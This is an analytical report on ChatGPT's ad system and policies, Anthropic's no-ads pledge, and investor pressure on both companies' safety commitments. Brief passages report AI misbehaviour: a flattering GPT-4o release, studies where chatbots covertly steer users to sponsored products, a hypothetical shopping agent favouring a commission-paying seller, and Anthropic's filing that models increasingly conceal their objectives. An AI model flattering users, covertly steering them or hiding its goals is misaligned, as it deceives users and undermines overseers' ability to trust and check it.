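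Advertisers don't buy exact keywords. They can supply "context hints," which describe the conversations where their product might be relevant.

OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes its ad auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price." The company has not published its formula. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.8, and a cookware shop bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4. The scores are 2.4 and 2.0, so the meal-kit company wins and pays $2.50 per click (2.0 ÷ 0.8). The cookware shop could still win by bidding more than $6, even though its ad is half as relevant.

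OpenAI initially told users in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that if several advertisers were competing, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. A relevance-weighted auction differs somewhat from this, because a large enough bid can beat a more relevant ad.

### Whether ads can influence answers

The advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes ChatGPT's replies. If OpenAI has built this as described, the separation prevents the most direct violation of answer independence, in which an advertiser's bid causes the chatbot to recommend that advertiser's product.

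Ads could still influence answers through training, or through OpenAI's choice of which model to release. Suppose OpenAI A/B tested two versions of ChatGPT, and one asked more often what the user was planning to buy. That version would have more conversations in which an ad fits, so it would earn more, even though the chatbot never sees an ad. If OpenAI considered revenue when choosing between the versions, advertising would have influenced the answers. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, but the GPT-4o update shows that a good result on a business measure can outweigh doubts about a model's behavior.

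*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users cannot audit any of this without access to training data and fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a model's behavior. An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check whether ad revenue is among the measures used to train models or approve releases. An audit would be a fairly cheap way to make the company's most important advertising promise credible.

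### Which people and conversations the rules exclude

OpenAI shows no ads on the Plus, Pro and business plans, or on accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. It identifies minors using the age on the account and an age-prediction system. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported in May that US advertisers could also reach people who were not logged in. A logged-out teenager has no account age to check, and it is unclear from OpenAI's rule for accounts how the company handles that case.

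The limits on topics have become much more specific since the January wording and, in some places, looser. The November 20 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bars ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, significant mental distress, grief, loneliness, housing instability or serious financial hardship. These exclusions cover many of the people OpenAI's own research had identified as vulnerable.

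But January's example was "health," while the November rule covers "a sensitive health condition" involving the user or someone close to them. A passing mention does not necessarily keep ads out of a conversation. The political rule now covers advocacy, persuasion and campaigning, and a separate rule covers contentious social issues, so a plain question about how a bill becomes law may be eligible for ads. OpenAI also accepts some health ads from approved US companies, including ads for hospitals, dental services, medical tests, health insurance and supplements. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that WeightWatchers was one of the advertisers whose results OpenAI promoted in October.

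These rules depend on software recognizing distress, which people often express indirectly. Someone who asks for the cheapest way to borrow $500 by Friday may be in serious financial hardship, or may only need to repair a boiler. OpenAI bars ads in the first case but accepts ads for personal loans in the United States. The system must also identify lonely or indebted users to keep ads away from them, and users have to trust OpenAI not to use that information for anything else.

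### What advertisers send and receive

Advertisers receive aggregate figures on views, clicks, spending, average prices and conversions (purchases or other actions they want), but not chats or personal details. An advertiser can still learn a little about an individual who clicks, because links can carry tracking codes that identify the ad. For example, a firm that aims a campaign at people planning to move abroad can guess what a visitor from that campaign had been discussing.

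Advertisers also report to OpenAI what people did after seeing or clicking an ad. They do this through a tracking tool called Pixel and through the Conversions API, which connects their computer systems to OpenAI's. OpenAI offers "custom audiences," a term that in online advertising usually means groups built from a company's own customer data. By late August, advertisers in most campaigns paid per click or used bidding aimed at an outcome such as a sale.

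In January, OpenAI promised not to sell users' data to advertisers. That promise did not cover data that advertisers give to OpenAI, which lets the company connect what people ask with what they later buy. Battelle summarized the pledges as a promise not to sell users' data while still leasing it in aggregate and targeting users personally. "Leasing" is a little unfair, since advertisers never hold the data, but they do benefit commercially from the conversations through targeting.

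### The January promises at the end of 2026

The first seven rows below come from OpenAI's principles, and the other four from its limits for the first test.

| January 2026 | Late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ads make AI more accessible | OpenAI says ads support the free plan, but has not published how much extra access they pay for | Impossible to check from outside |
| Ads do not influence answers | Separate systems, but no outside view of training or release decisions | Impossible to check from outside |
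| Ads are separate and labeled | Still true, including for picture ads | Kept |
| Chats stay private and data unsold | Advertisers' reports contain totals | Kept, judging by the tools advertisers use |
| Users can limit personalization or avoid ads | Both options remain, and free users can give up some daily messages to avoid ads | Kept |
| No optimizing for time spent | OpenAI does not publish its internal targets | Impossible to check from outside |
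| Trust comes before revenue | OpenAI says its trust measures remain strong, but does not publish them | Impossible to check from outside |
| Ads match the current conversation | Past chats can count too, depending on the country and the user's settings | Changed |
| Only logged-in adults see ads | US advertisers can reach logged-out users | Changed |
| No ads near health, mental health or politics | Narrower exclusions, and some health ads allowed | Changed |
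| No ads for under-18s | Same rule for accounts, unclear for logged-out users | Impossible to check from outside |

OpenAI had presented all three limits as a starting point, so it did not break any promises by changing them. But it made the first change within 24 days. The January plan was to match ads to the current conversation, and when the test began, the system also used past chats.

The promise about time spent also never ruled out a target for daily users like the one in the Code Orange memo.

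### About one dollar per user

At the end of August, ChatGPT had a little over a billion weekly users and its ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, or about $1 per user. A Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year and also sees ads.

One dollar per user per year equals about 17 ad views at the launch price of $60 per thousand, or one click every three years at $3 per click, the low end of the opening bids OpenAI recommends. If the average user sends 1,000 messages a year (an invented figure), ads bring in a tenth of a cent per message, which may be less than a reply costs. At these rates, OpenAI probably has more to gain by earning more from each conversation than by making conversations longer.

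OpenAI has strong reasons to pursue ad revenue. Emarketer's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* cites internal documents, seen by The Information, in which OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort* mentions outside estimates of $30 billion or more in yearly ad revenue by 2030. With 1.2 billion users, that would be at least $25 per user a year. To earn that much, OpenAI would need some combination of more ads, more expensive ads and many more users. In November it was still looking for buyers for its existing ad space. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* described agreements with two companies whose software places ads across many websites.

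Restraint in advertising could also raise revenue if it keeps people who might later subscribe. If 1% of a billion users moved from the free plan to Go, OpenAI would gain about $960 million a year, nearly as much as all its ads would bring in over a year at the August rate. But mild irritation with the free plan may persuade some people to pay, especially for Plus, which has no ads.

The average covers very different users. Weekly users include subscribers on ad-free plans, teenagers, and people in countries without ads. According to WrittenlyHub, fewer than 20% of eligible users saw an ad on a given day in the spring. According to Emarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*, an OpenAI executive said in August that 20% of users show "commercial intent." If all the ad revenue came from that 20%, each would be worth $5 on average, and someone comparing mortgages is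 presumably worth far more than someone choosing a hot sauce. OpenAI therefore has the strongest incentive to skew answers about large purchases, where bad advice also costs users the most.

### Anthropic's argument against ads

Anthropic published *Claude is a space to think* on February 4, 2026, five days before OpenAI's test began. In it, Anthropic promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers.

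Its main example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes such as stress, environment or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. The user might then be unable to tell whether a recommendation had a commercial motive.

This example is not quite a fair description of OpenAI's plan, because it concerns ads that affect the answer, which OpenAI had promised to prevent. But it shows how hard the boundary is to draw. Insomnia may be a sensitive health condition, a symptom of serious distress or an ordinary complaint after too much coffee, and OpenAI's rules could treat these differently.

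Anthropic's other arguments also apply to separate, labeled ads. Such ads give a company a reason to increase how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be short. Developers also do not fully understand how the goals they set affect a model's behavior, so adding an advertising goal could have unpredictable results. Finally, Anthropic argued that ad incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets, and that boundaries that were clear at first become less clear.

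The events of 2026 partly support this last argument. Within eight months OpenAI went from a text box matched to the current chat to custom audiences, bidding for sales, picture ads and sponsored chatbots. Most new ad businesses grow this way, and OpenAI had said it would add formats. The separation between ads and answers, which Anthropic cares about most, has not visibly changed.

Anthropic also overstates its freedom from commercial incentives when it writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer." A company that sells subscriptions wants people to renew and upgrade, and flattery can also help with that. Refusing ads keeps out a third party whose interests may conflict with the user's, but it does not make the company's interests identical to the user's.

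Anthropic says that if it needs to revisit its approach, it will be "transparent about our reasons for doing so." The pledge is therefore a statement of current policy, with a promise to give notice of any change. This is more candid than a vow never to show ads, which future management could break anyway.

### The Super Bowl commercials and Altman's reply

Anthropic's commercials used the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Actors played the chatbots. In one, a man asks a chatbot how to communicate better with his mother. It gives him sensible advice, then pitches a dating site where younger men meet older women.

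AIChief reported that Altman admitted to laughing but called the campaign "dishonest." He thought it deceptive to attack OpenAI with a kind of ad that OpenAI had specifically ruled out. The commercials did not name ChatGPT, but it was the best-known chatbot about to get ads, and many viewers would have made the connection. Altman was right that the commercials misrepresented OpenAI's announced design. Anthropic was more careful in its written argument, where it acknowledged that not all advertising is equivalent and that other companies might reasonably decide differently.

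Altman's second point was that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI is committed to free access. He added that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole United States. Anthropic has a free plan, so "rich people" is an exaggeration. But serving hundreds of millions of people who will never pay is a different financial problem from serving a much smaller number, and Anthropic proposes few solutions in its essay beyond discounts, smaller models and possibly cheaper subscriptions.

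### What the pledge costs Anthropic

Anthropic can afford to refuse ads because businesses provide about 80% of its revenue. If 50 million consumers used Claude each week (an invented figure), ads at OpenAI's August rate of about $1 per user would bring in $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that pace ads would add less than 0.2%. Even at $25 per user, they would add less than 4%.

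This makes the pledge weak evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice money for its users' benefit. It also makes the pledge fairly believable, since the company would gain little by breaking it and would look foolish after such a public campaign. The pledge would be harder to keep if Claude gained several hundred million free users while sales to businesses slowed.

The text is still on Anthropic's website without any amendment.

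Anthropic had already changed another promise that bore on users' trust. Until 2025, it did not normally train its models on consumers' chats, which privacy-minded users saw as a reason to choose Claude. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from the Free, Pro and Max plans unless users opted out. Existing users saw a notice with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, which was already on. They had until September 28 to choose, a deadline Anthropic later extended to October 8. It would keep data from users who allowed training for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. The change did not apply to business, government or education customers, or to companies using the API.

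Anthropic said the data would help it build safer and more capable models, and it did not start selling data to advertisers. It also announced the change in advance and let people refuse, so in one sense it was as transparent as it now promises to be if it ever reconsiders ads. But people in a hurry tend to accept a preselected switch, so the option to refuse does not mean that most users made a considered choice. The episode also suggests that Anthropic's consumer policies can change when the company wants something from consumers. In 2025 it wanted training data, and so far it has had little need to sell their attention to advertisers.

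### Hitzig's resignation

Goutbeek quotes a warning about manipulation from Zoë Hitzig, an economist and former OpenAI researcher who spent two years at the company, working partly on how it built and priced its models. Hitzig resigned on the day the ad test began and explained why in a New York Times essay that week.

Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, and did not argue that ads are wrong in themselves, but worried that later ones would not follow those principles because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. Facebook had also begun with promises about privacy and user control, which Hitzig said weakened under pressure from advertising. ChatGPT's users had created what Hitzig called an "archive of human candor" by telling the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought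 it had no ulterior motive.

Hitzig proposed other ways to fund access or govern users' data. Businesses that profit from AI could subsidize free use, an independent body could have binding power over how companies use conversations in advertising, or users could control their data through a trust or cooperative.

The best answer to Hitzig is that ChatGPT's users can leave more easily than Facebook's could, because they can switch to Claude or Gemini. OpenAI also depends on subscriptions, which bring in far more per person than ads do, so it has more to lose from distrust than a company funded by advertising. And without ads, many people would get fewer messages or a weaker model. This reply is strong for visible ads, because users can see when there are too many, but much weaker for commercial influence on the answers, because users can't leave over something they don't notice.

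### Whether people notice ads in answers

Experiments suggest that most people don't notice ads in chatbot replies. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use chatbots, some of which worked personalized product promotions into their replies. Participants had trouble detecting the ads, and they rated replies with unlabeled ads higher than replies without any. When the researchers disclosed the ads, people found them manipulative and less trustworthy. User ratings alone would therefore have favored the chatbot with hidden ads, just as they favored flattery at OpenAI.

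*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi et al., 2026) measured people's choices rather than their opinions. About 2,000 participants picked an e-book from a large catalog through either a conventional search page or a chatbot, and the researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. With search, 22% of participants chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61% did, and most didn't notice the steering. Labeling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect.

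Because the researchers assigned the sponsored books at random, the difference cannot be due to those books being better. But an e-book is a low-stakes choice, and people may resist more when spending a month's salary. Both experiments put promotion inside the conversation, which OpenAI says it does not do. They are evidence about what would happen if answer independence failed, and they suggest that few users would complain.

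They are more directly relevant to Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September, according to *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a chatbot that the advertiser sponsors. In the spring, Emarketer discussed an earlier plan for conversational ads and thought that opening them in a separate window could protect trust by keeping ads from cluttering the main chat. The Next Web feared that a dialogue resembling ChatGPT could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried. Salvi and colleagues' result on labels gives some support to The Next Web's concern, since people can know that a conversation is sponsored and still find it persuasive.

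### Agents that shop for the user

The next step is software that makes the purchase. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in December. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, written for British advertising agencies, cites an estimate that consumer spending through AI agents could grow from $944 billion in 2026 to $3.35 trillion by 2030. It also describes a shift "from influencing people to influencing agents."

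People on that $20 plan see no ads in ChatGPT, but commissions from sellers can still create a conflict of interest. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a small fee on each sale. It said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, one factor in their ranking was whether they had enabled OpenAI's checkout, which generated the fee. OpenAI said this was for users' convenience, which is plausible, but it also served OpenAI's financial interest.

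Commercial influence is harder to see when an agent does the shopping. Suppose one shop sells a kettle for $40 and pays a 3% commission, while another sells it for $38 and pays nothing. An agent that picks the first shop earns its maker $1.20 and costs the user an extra $2. The user gets a good kettle and may never learn that the other shop existed. There is no ad to label, and OpenAI's principle of answer independence refers to answers, not purchases.

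Anthropic also wants Claude to handle purchases, and says that the user, not an advertiser, should start any such interaction. That rules out unrequested promotion, but Anthropic's pledge, too, leaves open whether the company may take a commission when a user asks Claude to buy something. Either company could settle the question by refusing commissions. If they accept them, they could publish how often their agents choose a seller that pays a commission over a cheaper one that doesn't.

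## Investors, partners and safety commitments at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, far more than customers have paid them so far, so both rely on outside investors. Both have told the public that their legal structure protects safety from investors' demands. Outsiders can check part of that claim against contracts, filings and internal messages. The timing of safety policy changes is much weaker evidence, because both companies raise money so often that almost any change comes soon after a funding round.

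### OpenAI's path from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, and large models soon cost more to train than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, at most 100 times for the first round, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. An investor's payout was in effect

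payout = the smaller of *s* × *V* and *k* × *I*

where *s* is the investor's share, *V* is the total amount the company pays out, *I* is the investment and *k* is the cap. Suppose an investor puts in $10 billion for a 10% share with a cap of five times (invented figures). If the company eventually pays out $300 billion, the investor receives $30 billion and the cap makes no difference. If it pays out $1 trillion, the investor receives $50 billion instead of $100 billion. The cap therefore matters only if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, which is what its later investors were betting on.

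Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its main backer and supplier of computing. It had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but its influence was clear in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the plan, pointed out that the change would have left "an entirely separate nonprofit" devoted to philanthropy. The nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business.

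### What SoftBank's money depended on

On March 31, 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, which valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) listed "Funding Conditions" for the full amount. OpenAI had to change its "economic waterfall," the rules for dividing profits among investors and the nonprofit, by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in some circumstances. Fortune (2025) reported that if OpenAI failed to do so, SoftBank could cut its own contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion.

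This is documented influence, with $10 billion at stake, but the published condition concerned profits, not safety or the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. SoftBank still paid the last $22.5 billion in December (SoftBank Group, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). Two months later it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would bring its stake to about 13% (SoftBank Group, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026).

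OpenAI's first proposal apparently gave up more public control than SoftBank required to invest. SoftBank may well have preferred that plan, but its published conditions did not include removing the nonprofit, and it kept investing after OpenAI dropped the idea.

OpenAI's restructuring left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

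OpenAI also loosened a safety commitment during this period. In April 2025, two weeks after the SoftBank agreement, it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling models capable of severe harm. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly disclosed the adjustment. No public document connects this change to SoftBank. OpenAI gave competitors' behavior as the reason, which would have applied even without a new investor.

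### The attorneys general's conditions

State attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because the law treats a nonprofit's assets as belonging to its beneficiaries, and the attorney general represents those beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case they are "all of humanity," as noted in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California dropped their objections in October 2025 in return for commitments, most of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

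- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' returns.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but is not one of its directors.
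- OpenAI publishes a report on its mission at least once a year. It gives California 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission or the nonprofit's power to appoint directors.

The requirement to consider only the mission is unusually strict for a company of this size. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, directors can weigh a safety measure against its cost to shareholders.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It tried once, by dismissing Altman, but the attempt failed within a week. The two boards overlap heavily. OpenAI promised only that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards must supervise decisions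 they helped make, although they receive yearly training on their separate duties.

The memorandum also does not define a safety and security issue, and this weakness in the conditions matters more for consumer chatbots. The release of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, would probably count today, since OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in its standard safety tests. It is less clear whether a target for daily users or a decision to show ads near conversations about health would count. If OpenAI treats these as ordinary product decisions, its directors can consider profit. On young users, OpenAI promised only to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others," which would be hard to enforce.

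### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted a court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026).

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding on May 18, 2026, and dismissed the claims. She also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had aided OpenAI.

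The restructuring therefore stands. But the case ended before jurors could weigh whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* pointed out, so the verdict is not evidence that the change served the nonprofit's mission.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since 2021 and was never a nonprofit. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit. It later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) called the trust the company's main legal innovation.

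Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 before its public offering, describes shareholders' voting rights. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

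| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit chooses all of them | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders dominate the vote on the rest |
| Largest outside investors | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025, and SoftBank, about 13% after its 2026 investment | Amazon, 14.7%, and Google, 13.7% |
| What directors may consider on safety | Only the mission | The mission, the people affected and shareholders' returns |
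| Who can enforce that duty | The attorneys general | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Who can undo the arrangement | The nonprofit, by giving up its special shares after notice to California | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust |

On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety than Anthropic's, although Anthropic is known as the more cautious company. OpenAI's duty also has better enforcers. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over whether a public benefit corporation has balanced its interests properly, and shareholders would lose money from an expensive safety measure.

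Anthropic's protection depends more on who is in charge. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and sees the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." One of the trust's 2026 appointments, Ben Bernanke, is consistent with that view. He is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and an expert on financial crises, and Anthropic said he would help it anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies.

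### Amazon, Google and the cost of computing

Amazon and Google have little say in Anthropic's shareholder votes, but they influence the company in other ways. They supply its computers, sell Claude to their cloud customers and offer competing models (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google.

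Some of their funding also comes with conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its investment in Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copy of the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are. As with SoftBank and OpenAI, the condition is purely financial. But a revenue target gives management a reason to avoid anything that delays sales, which can include safety measures.

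The filing also shows how quickly Anthropic has to grow. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter and about 12 times the figure a year earlier. But it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of $5 billion of computing rented at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge related to its financing agreements (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*).

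Anthropic's spending commitments matter more for safety than its net loss. The company has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months. At the third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, which would not cover that $70 billion.

Anthropic could probably still afford to pause for a few months. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November. A pause of several years would be much harder, because Anthropic would still owe the other $825 billion unless it could resell the capacity or renegotiate.

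Before Anthropic's IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose. Even if some did, Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and reached a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). This gives some support to the idea that investors tolerate safety commitments, though they may have expected those commitments to cost very little.

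### The risks Anthropic described to investors

About 94 pages of Anthropic's roughly 300-page prospectus describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine that work. It added that the models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result."

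Companies have a legal reason to make such lists, since investors can sue them for leaving out a serious risk they knew about. The warnings are therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's caution than the same words would be in a voluntary statement. They are still useful for judging its safety claims, because if Anthropic becomes less able to measure its models' alignment, its assurances about their behavior should carry less weight.

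### Amodei's memo on Gulf investment

Anthropic's best-documented reversal on funding concerned Persian Gulf governments. It refused Saudi investment in 2024 on national security grounds, but in July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek funding from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

Amodei acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and called it a real downside. But he argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it much harder to keep developing the most advanced models. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business. Anthropic wanted purely financial investors with no influence over the company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round, in September.

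The memo is stronger evidence than timing alone, because Amodei stated the commercial reason directly. It shows that the company's leaders were willing to relax a principle when keeping it might mean losing their position in the race. Anthropic gave a similar reason seven months later, when it changed its main safety policy. The memo does not show that Gulf investors asked for weaker safeguards, and Anthropic never promised Claude's users that it would refuse their money.

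### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for preventing its models from causing catastrophes. The first version, from 2023, required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place as its models became more dangerous, and to stop developing more dangerous models if it didn't.

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on February 24. PC Gamer quoted the old pause commitment, and Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quoted part of the argument that replaced it. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, compared the other measures in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

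| | Original policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | The safety levels system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | No commitment to pause alone, because this "could result in a world that is less safe" |
| The most demanding safeguards | Anthropic had to meet them before its models reached the next level | Some are now recommendations for the whole industry, such as protection against theft by highly capable hackers |
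| Public reporting | System cards, which describe individual models | Also Risk Reports on overall risk, and a roadmap of safety goals that are not binding |

TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The decision now depends much more on their judgment. GovAI stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any existing safeguards.

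An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic also gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons, according to Firstpost. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careful one loses customers, researchers and influence, and the dangerous models arrive anyway.

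Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The old policy allowed revisions, and Anthropic had warned that it might make them if rivals made no similar commitments. But many readers understood the pause as unconditional, and some people who had spoken with Anthropic employees said the employees had never described it as depending on competitors.

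The critics have the better argument about the promise's value. A promise to pause is easy to keep when nobody else is close behind. Anthropic dropped its promise when competitors were racing ahead, which is when it mattered most. Still, if its leaders had already decided not to pause alone, telling the public was better than letting people rely on a false promise.

Anthropic's own explanation shows that competition influenced the change. There is no comparable evidence that any investor asked for it. Anthropic had large funding rounds around that time, but this is weak evidence of investor pressure because almost any decision it made that year would have been close to one.

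In the November filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the new version of the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Meeting that threshold would bring extra safety rules into effect.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same month that it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic kept a different safety commitment. It would not agree that the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, could use Claude for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump announced that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk."

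Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with it, ruling that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections.

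OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at about the time Anthropic's talks collapsed, and said the deal contained similar limits. This makes it harder to tell how much more Anthropic protected by refusing than OpenAI did by agreeing.

Still, the dispute is the strongest evidence in Anthropic's favor, because the company gave up government business and risked losing private customers too. Its leaders could not have counted on the refusal improving its reputation with consumers, even if it later did. Refusing two uses of Claude is also a different kind of commitment from pausing, which could have made Anthropic fall behind the other leading AI companies. Anthropic may be willing to lose some customers, as it did in the dispute, but not its position as a leading company.

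### Calls to slow AI development

By September 2026 Amodei was publicly calling for the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call. In November Amodei outlined a law for the most advanced AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

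David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes companies bending regulation to their own advantage, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. If compliance cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Leading companies might also welcome a rule that slows everyone down while they are ahead.

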